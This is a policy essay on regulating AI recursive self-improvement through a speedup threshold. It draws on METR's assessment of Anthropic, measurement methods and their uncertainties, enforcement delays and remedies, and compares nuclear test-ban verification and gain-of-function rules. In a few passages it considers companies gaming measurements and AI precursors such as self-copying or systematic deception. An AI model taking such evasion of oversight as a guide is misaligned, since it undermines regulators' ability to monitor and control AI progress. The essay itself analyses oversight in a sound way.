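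A speedup threshold makes a poor criminal law because it measures the combined effect of many teams' work. If ten teams each find a change that makes progress 15% faster, the changes together make it slightly more than four times as fast, but no team could have recognised its own work as illegal. American and Soviet weapons designers had a milder version of this problem under a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, because they couldn't predict the size of an explosion exactly.

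A company might not know whether it has crossed a speedup threshold, even afterwards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by mid-July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called exceeding 2 plausible. Both statements can be honest, and a company near a legal limit would naturally publish the first.

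Hiring and mergers could also push a company over the limit. If two laboratories merged and their combined staff worked much faster, the clause would apply even if no AI system had helped. Some people would welcome that, since rapid progress can be dangerous whatever causes it. But the law would then limit AI progress in general, and legislators who had promised only to stop RSI should acknowledge that it does more than that.

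Companies could also manipulate the measurement. They now want high scores, but under a speedup threshold a company near the limit would want low ones. It could choose tests on which its models already score near the maximum, since a model at 97% can gain only three more points. It could also leave a finished model untested. The regulator should therefore choose the tests, keep some of them secret and run them regularly on unreleased models.

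It is harder to stop a company from saving up improvements and adding them to its models gradually, so that its speedup stays just under the limit each quarter. This matters less than it seems, because an improvement can't make the models better at AI research until it is added to them. The danger is that the company could add all the saved improvements at once if it decided to ignore the law.

### How late the order would come

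Progress continues while regulators measure a speedup and act on it. As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose the limit is four times the old pace, the speedup doubles every six months, and a binding order comes 3.5 months after the limit is crossed.

The delay is fairly optimistic. METR took about 12 weeks from starting work at Anthropic to publishing its findings, according to the dates in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That leaves about three weeks to issue the order. The calculation also assumes that inspectors start on the day the company crosses the limit.

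A six-month doubling time is harder to justify, because nobody has measured how fast the overall speedup grows. Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to eight times two quarters later. Under Kwa's and Redwood's formulas, that implies that researcher output doubles about every seven months and progress in training methods about every 13. Six months is somewhat faster than either estimate, but a loop that was really compounding could become faster still.

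If *L* is the limit, *T* the doubling time and *D* the delay, with both times in months, the pace *t* months after the crossing is *L* × 2^(*t*/*T*). Adding this up over the whole delay gives:

Months of old-pace progress = *L* × *T* / ln 2 × (2^(*D*/*T*) − 1)

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. With the assumed numbers, the result is 34.6 × 0.498, or about 17 months. In 3.5 months, the company makes as much progress as it would have made in about 17 months at the old pace. A steady fourfold pace would have produced 14 months' worth, and the continuing acceleration adds the other three.

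To keep the pace below a danger level, the limit has to be lower than that level by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*), which is how much the speedup grows during the delay. The last column below is based on the assumption that four times the old pace is itself the danger level.

| Speedup doubles every | Old-pace progress before the order | Pace when the order arrives | Highest limit that keeps the pace below 4 |
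|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 16 months | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 17 months | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 months | 22 months | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 months | 27 months | 13.5 | 1.2 |
| 1 month | 60 months | 45 | None |

If the doubling time is six months, the limit has to be about a third below the danger level. If it is three months, the limit has to be 1.8 times the old pace, which Anthropic may already have exceeded, given METR's estimate of about two. If it is one month, the limit would have to be lower than the old pace, so this kind of rule could not work. A drafter doesn't know in advance which doubling time will apply, and the rule fails when AI progress is accelerating fastest.

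Averaging lengthens the delay. If the pace doubles every six months, a three-month average reaches four times the old pace when the current pace is already 4.7 times. By the time the order arrives, the company has made about 27 months of progress at the old pace since its actual pace crossed the limit. With a 12-month average, the current pace is 7.4 times the old one when the average reaches four, and the company makes about 61 months of old-pace progress before the order arrives. This is a strong reason to use a short window, even though it would cause more false alarms.

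### What a company must do once over the limit

A regulator can't confiscate a rate of progress the way police can confiscate a weapon. A company that has exceeded the threshold still has its better models, and its staff still know how they made them, so the regulator has to specify in its order what must change.

Undoing the progress is the least realistic choice, because the gains from a speedup come from hundreds of ideas, many of which an employee could remember. Regulators can order a company to delete a model, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 when it made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models developed using customers' photos. But Everalbum's offence concerned identifiable data. After a speedup, deleting the latest model would remove a dangerous tool only for a while, since the company could rebuild it faster than the first time.

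Stopping research altogether is clearer and easier to check than a speedup threshold. The mathematician Häggström argues for stopping in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), where he compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car and not just slow down. If the danger lies at some unknown level of capability, he is right that slowing down only postpones reaching it. A speedup threshold makes most sense for someone who thinks the extra time would be useful, for example because safety researchers could catch up. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes roughly that position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants to slow down but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

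A stop also needs a condition for ending it, because the company would resume with the same models and methods and could exceed the limit again within weeks.

To slow down, the company has to cut something, so the law's drafters again need a theory of which inputs matter. Computing power for research is an obvious candidate. By Redwood's formula, a company that changed nothing else would have to cut that computing power by 79% to halve the pace at which its training methods improve. Across the range of exponents Redwood considers plausible, the cut could be anywhere from 63% to 90%. A regulator would have to start with a guess, measure the pace again and adjust the cut. The regulator could at least correct mistakes this way, which a fixed ban on some activity would not allow.

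Amodei proposes what he calls a speed limit, under which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones until 60 to 90 days after finishing it. This rule doesn't measure speed, so it is an activity-based ban that expires. It could still serve as a remedy, because it would lengthen each cycle of self-improvement.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the waiting period's effect for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the waiting period began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay it by about two weeks. Postponing a large training run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two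 or three days. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but the large differences between them suggest that an order to slow down should restrict research and not only the next big training run. Lifland prefers limits on research computing and would lengthen the waiting period.

Whichever remedy the law chooses, it should make it a crime to disobey the order or hide results, but not to cross the limit, because no employee can reliably foresee that. The law could also require each company to agree in advance on what it will cut, and to start cutting as soon as a measurement shows that it is over the limit. If that reduced the delay from 3.5 months to one, the company in the original example would make about four months' worth of progress at the old pace before the cuts began, instead of 17.

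## Measuring speedup at a real company

A speedup threshold depends on accurate measurement, and the fullest measurement so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, written for the Associated Press, that Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment. A regulator enforcing a threshold would have to make a similar assessment without the company's invitation.

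### What METR did

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny, the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

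The team saw scores for unreleased models but, as Brinsa notes, neither requested nor received access to them. The team dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. A statute should do the same, because a model can start helping with research on that day, whereas a company can delay public release for as long as it likes.

Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. It could also redact anything that wasn't public. METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed material included estimates of progress in training methods and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a respectable reason, since publishing such information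 could cause the kind of acceleration METR was there to measure.

METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. An inspector with a legal right of entry wouldn't face that risk but could easily have a similar conflict over job offers, because AI companies want to hire people who understand this work.

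### The result under three limits

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make some of the apparent speedup only a correction. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.9 is the better guide to Anthropic.

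METR's overall judgement that the speedup is about 2x also draws on the redacted evidence. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3x or 3x.

Suppose a law had set its limit at 1.5, 2 or 3 times the old pace.

| Estimate | Speedup | Over 1.5? | Over 2? | Over 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 | Yes | No | No |
| Bottom of its 95% interval | 1.5 | No | No | No |
| Top of its 95% interval | 2.8 | Yes | Yes | No |
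| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | No | No | No |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | No | No | No |

A limit of 3 gives the same verdict in every row, but the verdict under a limit of 2 is uncertain. If we treat the confidence interval as a lopsided bell curve centred on 1.9, which is a crude approximation, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2.

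At a limit of 1.5, the main analysis makes a violation very likely, but a different analysis can put the speedup below the limit. The confidence interval covers only the noise in the scores under one method, and no formula gives the odds that another method was the right one. A company ordered to stop would hire an expert to defend 1.1 or 1.4, and the expert could do so honestly.

### A faster trend or a single jump

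Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result, because staff at the AI companies had been warning for some time, based on what they could see. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. He concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see one big step, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. But he says that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and ruled out that interpretation.

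In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, drew a more moderate conclusion from the same graph. dprkay had Claude redraw it in several ways and found that a substantial jump at Mythos fits well if the trend also becomes 1.63 times as steep. By this reading, Anthropic would still be over a limit of 1.5 but more safely under a limit of 2.

A ban that relies on a one-year average would not distinguish a jump in scores from a steeper trend. A jump adds points only once, perhaps because a company has trained an unusually large model, while a steeper trend keeps adding them. If the jump accounts for most of the measured speedup, that speedup will fall when Mythos drops out of the averaging window, even if the company changes nothing.

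One reason to take METR's estimate more seriously than its wide error bars suggest is that it went against expectations. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### If AI has to be the cause

If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old one (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). That is below a limit of 2, which AI's contribution would reach at that share only if the total speedup were 2.25. If AI's share is 45%, in line with Tadepalli's view that it is below half, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.4 times the old one, which is also below a limit of 1.5.

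Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because the reasons for it are redacted. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't refute Tadepalli, who emphasises computing power for experiments rather than for training runs. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So AI can cause most of a speedup while people still direct the work.

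Anthropic's current safety policy, in force since July 2026, has a looser test of causation, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The test is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is *plausibly* attributable to the automation of AI research. The whole speedup then counts, including any share due to other causes.

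Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The same measurements put the company well within a limit of 2 if a lawyer has to prove how much of the speedup AI caused, and at or over the limit if AI only has to be a plausible cause. The wording on causation in a speedup threshold is therefore likely to matter as much as the number.

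### Anthropic's reports on itself

Before METR's visit, the main public evidence was Anthropic's own risk reports. In the first report to cover automated research, from February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe "very low". It argued mainly that Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, was far from able to do all of the company's AI research.

The evidence was already thin. The model scored 0.613 on one internal set of research tests. A score below 0.6 would have shown that it was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher, so the tests could no longer rule this out. Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 technical staff. It reported that none of them thought that, given three months of work on the surrounding tools, the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher.

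METR reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. It thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

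The February report gave Anthropic's best estimate, held with low confidence, that progress had been "relatively steady over the last year or so". METR now dates the acceleration from October 2025, so the company with the most complete data had not detected the change four months after it began. METR had hindsight and used a different measure, but an inspector in February would have had neither the hindsight nor that measure. The previous section counted delays from the day a company crossed the limit, but it may take months of new models before anyone can tell that the company has crossed it.

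Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic saw signs of acceleration and had no plan to release "Model 2", an internal system that appeared to be stronger than Mythos. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, attributed the lower confidence partly to Anthropic's models having reached the top of the scale on its best tests.

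According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its private estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the same private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had crossed the early warning threshold. Both positions are reasonable, because the figure of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold and no measurement in this field is nearly that precise.

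### Asking the staff

Instead of using benchmarks, a regulator could ask researchers how much AI helps them. The answers are easy to collect but vary widely. In February, the 16 respondents to an Anthropic survey estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work. A month later, the median in another Anthropic survey was fourfold. By the autumn, informal reports from staff had reached about twelvefold, according to Cotra.

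Better models surely explain some of this rise, but the surveys also asked different people. Anthropic noted that the February median was lower than in earlier surveys aimed at the heaviest users, so a company could get a low figure by choosing whom to survey.

A reported speedup can also exceed the increase in the value of the work, which is what a regulator cares about. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median change in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times. If a researcher makes three charts in the time one used to take, and only the first was worth making, she is working three times as fast without producing more value. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and METR saw reasons to doubt even these figures.

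A randomised trial would normally show how much AI speeds up work. METR has run trials in which developers list the tasks they plan to do and are randomly told which ones they may use AI for. But by early 2026, developers were keeping some tasks off the list. One told METR that he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Such a trial leaves out the tasks on which AI helps most, so it underestimates the speedup. A regulator could fix this by drawing tasks from a company's complete records, but it would then have to order researchers to spend 20 hours on jobs that AI could finish in two. It would also learn only how AI affects single tasks.

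Cotra instead works backward from a doubling of overall progress, which she estimates would require training methods to improve about two to three times as fast. If researchers and experimental computing matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because the easy improvements would have run out after months of faster progress. She notes that ten is close to what staff report.

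The match is suggestive, but the range is wide and she calls her figure very uncertain. A few months earlier, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's employees even four times as fast. Either the speedup grew remarkably fast in between, or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

### Counting the code

Code leaves records, so nobody has to rely on what researchers remember or feel. Kwa's estimate of a 2.8-fold uplift from eight times as much code comes from a simple formula. If *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, the uplift *U* is:

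*U* = *M*^β

The estimate sets β at one half and assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.2.

Kwa shows that the answer hardly changes even if code is a poor substitute for the rest of research, such as thinking and reading results.

| How easily code replaces other work | How much faster coding must be | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
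|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If extra code is of little use by itself, researchers spend less time coding and most of their day on other work, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If code can easily replace other work, they spend nearly all their time coding, and AI need only have made coding about five times as fast. The two effects almost cancel, partly by luck, because they cancel best when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to the eightfold rise here.

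The choice of β matters much more. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the formula gives 1.9, and if they spent 70%, it gives 4.3. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable. Nobody can now measure how Anthropic's researchers divided their time before AI.

The eightfold figure is also uncertain, as Anthropic has warned. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing by the middle of that range, 1.83, reduces the real increase in code from eightfold to 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code, the uplift then falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also write code they barely need, or write it because doing so has become fun.

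Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no person besides Kwa did. A regulator could best use the derivation to cross-check what a company reports. It would be a bad basis for a legal limit, since a company could lower its score by telling its models to write shorter programs.

### Tests that run out

The best evidence for a speedup is still how well the models perform, which is becoming harder to establish. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's spring assessment of Mythos Preview, the model had already beaten the best human results on every task in the company's automated research tests.

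Tests on which models already get top scores understate a real speedup. Adding harder tests helps, but a threshold compares the present pace with an old one, and old models may fail almost all of the new tasks. An index can connect the two sets of tests through models that have taken both, though this adds error. Harder tests also take longer to make. METR rates tasks by how long people need for them, so someone has to spend weeks on a task before a model's success at it is informative.

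METR's update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, two of which Newsroom America describes in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks. AI could be gaining research judgement at a quite different pace, which nobody has measured.

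Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the benchmarks make AI progress look more alarming than it is. He compares them with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. An extrapolation from benchmark scores implied that by September the best models could complete tasks of nearly 27 hours with 80% reliability, while OpenAI's record of real work implied about 12 minutes. Naam adds that the real-work figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

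Real work is messier than a test, and Naam's evidence is a reason to doubt that a speedup on benchmarks carries over to it. But his evidence is only weak evidence about whether Anthropic sped up. Employees hand over harder and vaguer jobs as models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate even if the models were getting much better. Naam also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company has published less than OpenAI.

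### What a regulator could prove

With METR's data, a regulator could show that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before on tasks with clear answers, since even the lowest estimate from METR's alternative analyses is 1.1 times the old pace. The regulator could also make a good case that the new pace was less than three times the old one, but could not prove whether it had doubled.

Whether a company has exceeded a limit of 2 therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose future measurements have about the same proportional uncertainty as this one. If the regulator may act only when the whole 95% interval is above the limit, the central estimate must be well above the limit before it can act. If the company must show that the whole interval is below the limit, the regulator can act much sooner.

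| Limit in the law | Estimate at which the regulator can prove a violation | Estimate at which the company can no longer prove compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

A limit of 2 could thus work like a limit of 2.5 under the strict standard or 1.4 under the loose one. The strict standard suits criminal charges, and the loose one suits a duty to slow down while inspectors look more closely. With a limit of 1.5, however, the loose standard would apply even to a company that had not sped up at all.

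The law can reduce the uncertainty by requiring the regulator to publish the arguable choices before it has any results: the index, the starting date, the models that count and the method of fitting the trend. This wouldn't make the method correct, but it would stop both sides from picking one after seeing which answer it gave.

Anthropic's redactions kept the evidence from the public and its competitors, but a regulator could see all of it under a duty of confidentiality, as a court can. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asks what meaningful independent evaluation would require. Part of the answer is that a second team should be able to repeat the analysis with the same data. But access wouldn't remove all the uncertainty, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's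 own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

Even a perfect figure for 2026 would not show whether the speedup is compounding. A pace of 1.9 times the old one could be a one-time gain from good coding agents or an early point in a continuing acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. A second measurement six months later could distinguish between these possibilities, but by then, at the present pace, Anthropic would have made as much further progress as it used to make in eleven months.

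## What earlier bans on research and weapons show

Some campaigners define the AI they want to ban as whatever could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (LessWrong, 2025), a corporate lawyer objects that a court could apply such a definition only after the extinction had happened. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) The lawyer wants the law to prohibit precursors instead, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help or to deceive people systematically. A company that had such a system would be liable regardless of intent, much as European regulators can fine a company for weak data security even if nobody has broken in.

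This objection rules out extinction as a legal test, but it doesn't apply to a speedup threshold. AI progress at several times its old pace is an intermediate outcome, so a regulator can measure it while there is still time to prevent extinction, unless progress is accelerating very fast.

### Whether the words have to be precise

The lawyer's demand for precision is harder to meet. It is partly a reply to tsvibt, who asked in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) how much it would matter if nobody could define AGI exactly. tsvibt, who disclaims any knowledge of policy, notes that courts already decide what defendants intended and believed, for example in murder trials. A ban could also slow research without being fully enforceable, because most researchers want to publish their work and have society approve of it. tsvibt also suggests making it illegal to pay someone whose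 job description explicitly mentions making AGI. A company could get around this by rewriting the job description, but recruiting would be harder if it couldn't say what the job was.

The lawyer replies that society can tolerate a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not an AGI ban that is "80% avoided". Murderers also face prison, whereas an AGI ban would probably resemble the EU's AI Act, under which companies pay fines. Multinationals already arrange their tax affairs right up to the legal limit.

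The point about fines supports heavier penalties, which the Sanders–Casar bill already has. The tax example arguably supports the other side, since a company can go right up to a line only if it knows where the line is. A commenter who works in Tokyo said Japan's tax authority deals with this by keeping some lines vague, publishing non-binding answers to companies' questions, and penalising companies that exploit a loophole in bad faith. The lawyer worried that under such a system companies would move their most dangerous projects abroad.

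The lawyer's main evidence for precise thresholds is nuclear arms control, but several of the examples are not bans. International inspectors assume a country could make a bomb from eight kilograms of plutonium. They use that figure to plan inspections, and countries may legally own far more. The missile figures, a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometre range, come from voluntary export guidelines. The nuclear testing treaties do contain prohibitions, but their history only partly supports the case for precision.

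### A limit of 150 kilotons

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. As van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could respond, his secretary of state learned that the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismologists could have monitored any of the three limits. The Americans most likely chose the highest because it interfered least with their weapons programme.

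The limit took effect almost two years later. Before then, the United States tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times the future limit and collected enough data for its next generation of missiles. It assumed the Soviets were doing the same. A speedup threshold announced in advance would encourage a similar rush. If its baseline included the months before the law took effect, companies that rushed would also be allowed a faster pace afterwards. The baseline should therefore end before anyone proposes the law.

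At 150 kilotons, *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* explains, detecting an explosion and recognising it as nuclear are easy, but estimating its size was "remarkably contentious". Seismologists measure the waves from an explosion and convert their magnitude into kilotons with a formula:

Magnitude = *A* + *B* × log(yield) + correction for the site

The Americans had worked out *A* and *B* from explosions in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, had cold, solid rock that transmits waves strongly. Without a correction, the formula made Soviet tests look much bigger than they were. The Americans knew how large this error could be because the Nevada formula had given a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion they set off on an Alaskan island in 1965.

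In 1977 an American scientific panel unanimously agreed to correct for the geology, but it adopted only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The congressional Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have best estimates above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many came out above the limit. This is the expected result if both countries were obeying the treaty and often testing close to the limit, since about half of all 150-kiloton explosions will measure slightly over 150.

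The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* took the opposite view. It argued that the Soviets really were cheating, and that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid challenging them. But the Alaskan explosion had shown the need for a correction nine years before there was a treaty to violate. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed neglected geology for the accusations. (Van der Vink directed the congressional study, so that study and his later paper are not independent evidence.)

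The Reagan administration preferred a different method, which estimated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried nearby. In 1988 it invited Soviet scientists to Nevada to see the method used on an American explosion. The cable measurements put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently a violation, but American officials declared the test within the limit. The Soviets reported that their own distant seismic stations, a technique the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that year's joint experiments led to the treaty's ratification in December 1990.

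A regulator measuring AI progress should worry most about systematic error, such as the wrong formula that caused the false accusations, because it skews every measurement the same way. Seismic estimates also had a random error, usually within a factor of two either way, but a country couldn't rely on it to hide cheating. A 300-kiloton explosion had about one chance in 40 of measuring below 150 kilotons and the same chance of measuring above 600, so repeated tests would sooner or later have exposed the cheating. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic is proportionally narrower than the seismologists' factor of two, but it doesn't cover systematic error.

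Each side could have removed most of the systematic error by telling the other the true yields of a few explosions. The treaty provided for this, but only after ratification, which the United States delayed partly because it said it couldn't verify the limit. The exchange happened in 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect. A speedup law should therefore require calibration before its limit applies. For example, all the covered companies could run their tests on the same older models, so that the regulator could see whose index gave higher results than the others.

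Two other provisions are worth copying. The treaty allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, under what officials called the "whoops" clause. A companion treaty applied the same 150-kiloton limit to individual peaceful explosions, such as those for excavation. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, an American document from the time, says there was "no essential distinction" between the technologies of nuclear weapons and peaceful nuclear explosives. Similar reasoning counts against exempting safety research from a speedup threshold, because a safety method can also make models more capable, and that improvement counts whatever the researchers intended.

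The limit did little to slow the arms race. Between 1976 and 1990 the two countries conducted about 500 underground explosions and kept developing new weapons. A speedup threshold set high enough for every company to accept could likewise do little to slow recursive self-improvement.

### A ban on any nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, sets no numerical threshold that parties could dispute. Its first article, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion".

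The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. *Article I*, an American analysis of the text, explains that the United States thought a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five recognised nuclear powers all take the term to mean any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. So the "zero-yield" rule, which the lawyer cites as a model of precision, is a shared understanding of a term that the negotiators deliberately left undefined. This supports tsvibt's side. But the negotiators could leave the term undefined because people agree about nearly every case, whereas they disagree about whether an agent that tunes a training pipeline counts as recursive self-improvement.

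The nuclear test ban has worked better than its legal status suggests. Although 188 countries have signed it, it is not in force because nine countries that must ratify it have not done so. Even so, the Arms Control Association says that no state is openly violating it, after an era in which countries set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions.

Even a limit of zero is hard to enforce for very small explosions. In 2026 the United States accused China of having conducted a very low-yield test in June 2020, but the available seismic data are inconclusive. Inspectors could visit the site at short notice only if the treaty were in force. On 30 September the US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026), set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of such tests. A ban on *any* AI contribution to AI research would face a similar problem far more often, because AI makes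 small contributions every hour.

The treaty also leaves much weapons work legal. Countries may design and produce nuclear weapons, model explosions on computers, and run experiments with nuclear material that stop short of an explosion. They may also prepare for a test. The negotiators rejected a ban on preparations as unnecessary, too hard to define, and too complicated and costly to verify. The United States also wanted to be able to resume testing if it withdrew.

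A ban meant to stop recursive self-improvement has to cover preparations too. The closest equivalent to a nuclear explosion is a large training run, and banning only that would leave most of the self-improvement loop legal, just as the test ban leaves most of weapons designers' work legal.

The Office of Technology Assessment suggested starting with a limit that seismologists could already verify, about 10 kilotons, while building a monitoring network for a lower one. The two countries would then reduce the limit as they gained experience. A legislature could do the same with a speedup threshold, starting at three times the old pace and lowering it as measurements improved. But AI progress might accelerate faster than the measurements improve.

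### Gain-of-function research

American rules on dangerous biology are probably the closest parallel to a ban on RSI, because officials have to judge research before anyone knows what it will produce. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the controversial kind can make viruses more dangerous. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS if it could reasonably be expected to make the viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) halted about 20 projects and later let roughly half of them resume.

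The pause applied to experiments based on their *expected* results, which places it between an activity-based and an outcome-based ban. Its big advantage over both was that officials didn't have to list every laboratory technique that might be dangerous or wait for a dangerous virus to exist.

Its weakness is that it depends on someone's forecast. When the government replaced the pause with a review process in December 2017, it kept the test of what researchers could reasonably anticipate. Over the next five years, the review committee considered only a few projects. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the policy for not defining "reasonably anticipated". Under such a rule, a researcher who forecasts an unremarkable result may not need permission. An AI company might likewise sincerely forecast that its next hundred experiments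 would bring modest gains.

Expectations can also be honestly wrong. NIH funded the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and decided that the hybrid viruses the researchers were making fell outside the pause. As a precaution, it required EcoHealth to report immediately if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In one experiment, mice infected with a hybrid became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH told Congress in 2021 that nobody had expected this and that EcoHealth had failed to report it promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in its 2018 progress report. (According to NIH, these viruses were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source.)

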